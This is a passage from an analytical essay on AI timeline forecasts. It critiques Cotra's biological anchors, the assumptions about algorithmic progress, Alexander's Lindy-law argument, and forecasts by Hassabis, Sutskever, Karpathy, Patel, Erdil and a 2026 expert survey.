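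For the evolution and genome anchors, which estimate the compute needed to search for fast learning, the harder problem is whether these gains transfer. Researchers usually measure efficiency at predicting text, recognising images or answering benchmark questions. A 3-fold yearly gain at predicting text shortens the search only if the same improvements also help a system learn from little experience. The faster column of the table is therefore most credible for the short-horizon anchor, whose training resembles what developers already do, and least credible for the evolution anchor.

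### Do the extreme anchors cancel out?

Alexander argues that the choice among anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest cancel out, and that a forecaster who kept only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would get nearly the same date. The rough calculation in the table supports this, since the medium-horizon anchor alone gives 2050. Alexander also gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, while Cotra's figure was 10⁴¹. This makes almost no difference to the median, which depends on how much probability lies above it and not on how far above.

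A commenter on LessWrong objected that such averaging hides unsound estimates. Averaging works well when several methods measure the same quantity with independent errors. It can also work when a forecaster is unsure which of several reasonable possibilities is true. The commenter argued that the neurons of nematodes have no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a process producing such an estimate gives reason to distrust its other results. The commenter's comparison, admittedly exaggerated, was to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth by balancing the Second Coming against the arrival of generous aliens.

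The reply is right that cancellation is not evidence for the middle anchor. The medium-horizon estimate needs its own support. The dismissal of nematodes is less convincing, because counting them is relevant if developers must repeat a search like evolution's, though that premise is doubtful.

Cancellation also protects only the median. Cotra had told Filan that the odds for the next five or ten years are much more sensitive to the weights, and those odds matter to anyone preparing for AGI by 2030. Almost all of the early probability comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so putting too much weight on the evolution anchor lowers the early odds without moving the median very far.

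*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the model a big step forward but doubts that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, since its estimates of the required computation span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Karnofsky argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date even if most of the specific criticisms are correct.

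The forecast has done poorly as a limit on how soon AGI might come. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. One cause, which Marius Hobbhahn identified in 2022, is that the model used fixed numbers for the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress. If Cotra had used a range for each, the model would have given the early dates more probability and made the importance of algorithmic progress easier to see.

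### What recent systems show about the anchors

Training runs have not grown smoothly. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the earlier GPT-4.5, as OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer when answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, as of October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth in chip sales, which covers all uses and not just the largest training run, is slower than the 3.6-fold annual growth in training computation but faster than the 1.9-fold that Cotra's spending and price assumptions imply.

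Starting from 10²³ FLOP, six years of 3.6-fold annual growth gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a frontier model in 2026. With 3-fold annual algorithmic progress, this is equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 methods, which is ten times the lifetime anchor's adjusted median and a thousandth of the short-horizon estimate. With 10-fold annual progress, it is equivalent to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, just past the short-horizon anchor and within a factor of 20 of the genome anchor. The economy is not growing ten times faster than before, so the lifetime anchor now looks too low. Developers have reached the short-horizon anchor only if the higher estimate of progress is right and applies to the skills that TAI needs. On either estimate, the evolution anchor is still more than eight orders of magnitude away.

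Alexander also uses recent results to judge the horizon lengths. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. By February 2026 the best systems could complete tasks of several hours and were approaching a full day. Alexander concludes that this rules out the anchor based on seconds, and that a horizon of years is unlikely because most projects can be split into shorter ones.

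The first conclusion treats two different quantities as the same. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon concerns how soon useful feedback arrives during training. A model could learn mostly from next-word prediction, with feedback at every word, and then complete work lasting hours. If so, METR's results would be evidence for short-horizon training. The results are confounded, however, because developers now also use reinforcement learning on longer tasks. One LessWrong commenter estimated, without giving a derivation, that this method is a thousand to a million times less efficient than learning from text. Cotra's formula would predict a large penalty of this kind when feedback comes only at the end of a long task.

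Cotra attributed the lack of a model that masters unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do to the cost of training one. She thought it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is now less than half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-5, so cost explains the lack much less well. But training GPT-5 wasn't the experiment Cotra described, which would train a much smaller model specifically to learn new games. METR's task lengths are no substitute for that experiment either, because a model may do a day's programming by drawing on millions of similar programs in its training data. To compare a model's sample efficiency with a person's, researchers would have to give both a game that neither had seen in any form and count the hours of play each needed to become good at it.

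## Forecasters who say new ideas are needed

Cotra's six anchors all assume that researchers could build TAI with 2020 methods if they had enough computation. She put 10% weight on "none of these" to cover the possibility that they could not. She called 25% defensible, but did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, allows for a model a hundred million times larger than those of 2020. Few experts had thought about what a training run of that size could do, so even someone very pessimistic about machine learning could accept that it might be enough.

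To get a date, she assumed that if 10⁴¹ FLOP is too little, nobody will build TAI this century. Raising the weight on that possibility from 10% to 25%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, lowers the chance that TAI becomes affordable by 2050 from 47% to 39%, and by 2100 from 78% to 65%. Her rate of algorithmic progress includes ordinary inventions, but the model has no place for a large missing idea that somebody finds in, say, 2035. Many of the people who think new ideas are needed expect roughly that.

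### What is supposed to be missing

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to asking for strong built-in priors. In an October 2025 lecture that Buntz (2026) describes in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, Marcus argued that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that large language models copy only one of them, the prediction of sequences. He wants modular and hybrid systems, whose designers choose the parts before learning starts. He gave no date for AGI and suggested that it might not be the right goal for now.

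Marcus also argued that scaling was running out, citing two disappointing models from 2025. That argument is now out of date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that by autumn 2026 an AI system had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Such results don't settle whether a modular system would learn from less experience.

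Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks LLMs are a dead end, but wants less built in than Marcus does. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that AI needs a world model to predict the consequences of its actions (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). His proposed architecture predicts a compressed description of what will happen next instead of every pixel or word. The architecture is a prior, since people design it in advance, but the system learns its knowledge of the world from video. LeCun attached no date to the proposal.

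Some researchers want a new approach with fewer priors than today's systems have. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes a start-up founded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games without studying human play. Silver hopes to reach superintelligence the same way, through trial and error with no human data. The same article quotes the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who doubts that people are better than AI systems at learning in general. They may only be better at learning what matters in the human world, such as faces and social decisions, and those inborn biases would not help an AI system predict how a protein folds.

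Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed four gaps in current AI in January: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. Evolution may have given people the first two abilities, though Hassabis has not proposed copying evolution to get them. Transformer reports that he saw a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the highest levels of creativity. In January he expected it in five to ten years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports that by October he expected it in two to three, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives his forecast as 2028 or perhaps 2029. He can hold both this forecast and the 50% estimate only if he expects researchers to find any missing ideas quickly.

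### Two views of what evolution supplied

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks the most basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that evolution might explain part of the difference. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit very strong priors for both. Sutskever recalled that at five, having seen little outside his parents' house, he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. He therefore concluded that the human advantage is "probably not so much a complicated prior" as a better way of learning.

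The argument has a gap, because people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for language, spatial reasoning or planning. Even if the argument succeeds, it counts only against inborn knowledge, not against an inherited way of learning.

Sutskever suggested that emotions are one part of it. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Perhaps evolution hard-coded emotions to guide people's decisions in the same way. In Cotra's terms, a good value function shortens the effective horizon, because useful feedback arrives before the task is over. Sutskever thought emotions might be simple enough for people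 to map, in which case engineers could write this prior down without searching for it. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, in 5 to 20 years.

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, gave more weight to inborn knowledge when he spoke to Patel a month earlier, in *Andrej Karpathy*. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. But Karpathy does not want to rerun evolution, which nobody knows how to do. He called pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict internet text, a "crappy evolution" that gives the model a usable starting point. On this view, developers already get a substitute for the human inheritance from data.

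Patel objected that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must pass on a way of acquiring it. Karpathy agreed that the genome encodes learning algorithms, and answered that pretraining both fills a model with facts and builds internal circuits that can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. He suspected that models rely too much on the facts and so do badly when a task is unlike anything online. He hoped that researchers could remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. He therefore thought models need better learning machinery and perhaps *less* prior knowledge. He expected the remaining work, including continual learning and better use of computers, to take about a decade. He based this estimate on intuition from some 15 years in the field.

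Steven Byrnes, who rejected the evolution analogy because he expects people to write the learning algorithm, wants a method closer to the brain's. According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Byrnes believes that no change to an LLM's later training could make it a real continual learner. The commenter did not know why Byrnes believes this, and added that a company that replaces its model every few months has little reason to let each one keep learning. Another commenter pointed out that continual learning is of little use without sample efficiency. An assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new employee picks up in five or ten.

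In Byrnes's view, the date of AGI depends very little on computation. He thinks the learning within one lifetime is the right comparison, and the largest training runs have probably passed even the raised lifetime anchor. The remaining wait is for someone to work out the algorithm, and trends in chips or spending don't measure how long that will take.

### Later or sooner

Jennifer Lin argued that natural selection searched a wider range of designs than current neural networks cover, and she thought the need for a paradigm shift could add more than 30 years to a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, started from a similar premise but expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. Scott Alexander describes the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

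Yudkowsky objected that a steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot describe a change of method. If algorithms only doubled in efficiency every two or three years, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, with 8 to 16 times as much computation. He thought this plainly false. He argued that AGI would come by a route forecasters did not yet know, and probably before anyone could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force.

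But an unknown route could also be longer. Moravec's forecast, which left out the computation needed for training, was too early. Yudkowsky still expected new methods to save computation on balance. He placed the right anchor somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from each experience. Better methods would move training closer to childhood. This is a reason to expect improvement in the long run, but forecasters can't use it to predict when that improvement will come.

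Readers of Yudkowsky's essay offered a way to fit new paradigms into a forecast based on computation. Carl Shulman argued that researchers generally develop new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with them. Mark Xu added that each method improves over a certain range of computation and then stalls, and that a new method mainly extends the range. Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs illustrates this pattern. Modern software would have let the 1995 computer champion win with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. At the 2015 standard of play, better software contributed more than better hardware, because the old programs could not practically scale up that far.

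If new methods always follow computing power in this way, a missing idea adds little delay. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the relationship would hold across very different algorithms. This doubt is strongest for fast learning, because the evidence for the relationship comes mainly from board games, image recognition and text prediction.

### A rule for the next paradigm

Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He granted, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer, and denied that this makes it remote. The transformer was nine years old. By Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already, the next such advance should take about nine more years, with a 25% chance that it takes three or less. His figures fit this formula, where a is the age of the current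 method:

P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

The formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the T years that a method stays on top. The fraction already over, a/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t years when T is greater than a + t, which means that a/T is less than a/(a + t). The probability of this is a/(a + t).

A 25% chance of success within t years means a 75% chance of a longer wait. Setting a/(a + t) to 0.75 gives t = a/3, which is three years for the transformer. If AGI needs something as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, t is a little over five years.

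| Chance that the advance has come | As large as the transformer (a = 9) | As large as deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2029 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2042 |
| 75% | 2053 | 2074 |

This is a good answer to anyone who treats a missing paradigm as a reason to ignore AGI. It also makes Cotra's assumption look severe, because the chance of waiting beyond 2100 is 11% (9/83) for an advance the size of the transformer and 18% for one the size of deep learning. However, Cotra applied her assumption only to cases where 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough, and those cases might need a larger idea than either. The rule also leaves a one-in-four chance that the next advance the size of the transformer comes after 2053.

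The forecast depends heavily on which past case is chosen. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that he dates to 1967, and deep learning. Someone using the rule in 1976, when the perceptron was nine years old, would have given a 25% chance of an equally large advance by 1979. Deep learning came 31 years after that. The rule allowed a 21% chance of a wait that long, so the gap does not refute it, but a single interval is weak evidence about the length of the next one. Alexander expects faster progress now because there are far more researchers and AI systems are starting to help.

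The argument also assumes that one new idea is enough, while Hassabis speaks of one or two. If AGI needs two independent ideas and researchers look for both at once, a 25% chance of finding each within three years gives about a 6% chance of finding both. That chance reaches 25% only after nine years. The next great advance also may not be the one that AGI lacks.

Finally, developers have to be able to scale the new method quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander attributes most of the delay to building up computing power that laboratories now have. Sutskever's examples suggest that at least testing a new idea takes little computing power: AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Data may be harder to get than computing power. World models need first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so scarce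 that start-ups pay people to film themselves doing laundry. One founder told the publication Transformer that these models are at about the stage of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. If a new method again took five years to mature, the 25% date would move from 2029 to 2034.

Alexander's second argument is that laboratories will not seriously pursue other methods while scaling works, and will find a replacement within months if scaling stops working. This weakens his first argument, because if few people have been searching, the nine years since the transformer are weak evidence of how long a determined search would take.

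### What the current dates depend on

Patel is the clearest example of someone who still thinks models lack a human ability but no longer expects a long wait. On the Limitless Podcast he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In November he said that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Yet in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still said that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and that their weak learning abilities limit their usefulness. He changed his forecast because he now expects AI systems to find the missing methods themselves.

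His evidence is the speed of progress in mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. AI research also has scores to aim at, such as a model's accuracy on text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game test is close to the experiment Cotra had in mind. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. How much this matters depends on what kind of idea is missing. Researchers had identified attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, before 2017, and one of Patel's friends argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. AI might find the next idea like that by searching persistently through known techniques, but it might be unable to find a wholly new principle of learning this way.

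Some progress has needed no such principle. In a study that Patel commissioned, better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did, mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating it artificially. The study concerns text prediction, so it does not show whether better data also produces faster learners.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself through many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%, and expected current models' inefficient use of data to "melt away" once AI does the research. They therefore disagree mainly about how fast automated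 research would go. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by 2027, but beating a game doesn't require learning it as fast as a person does. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu made an economic argument unrelated to priors. They expect very capable AI to be only one part of the next transition, just as the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful engines.

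The latest dates come from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates are conditional on this happening this century, so they leave out the possibility that it doesn't, which Cotra gave a probability of at least 10%. The panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind.

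| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | What the date mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028–29 | All human cognitive abilities | Fast and continual learning; perhaps one or two new ideas |
| Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | At least equal to the best experts in every field | AI taking over AI research |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | 2030–45 | Learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | A better learning algorithm, which people may inherit |
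| Karpathy, October 2025 | About 2035 | Can work like an employee | Continual learning and many practical problems |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 (median) | Full automation | Speed of automated research; changes across the economy |
| Survey, spring 2026 | 2047 and 2050 (medians) | Beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | The slowest occupation to fall |

Differences in definition explain less of the spread in dates than they might seem to. The survey's milestone is demanding because one occupation that is hard to automate can delay it. Patel's is harder still because it requires AI to equal the best experts, not just the top tenth of professionals, yet his date is about 20 years earlier.
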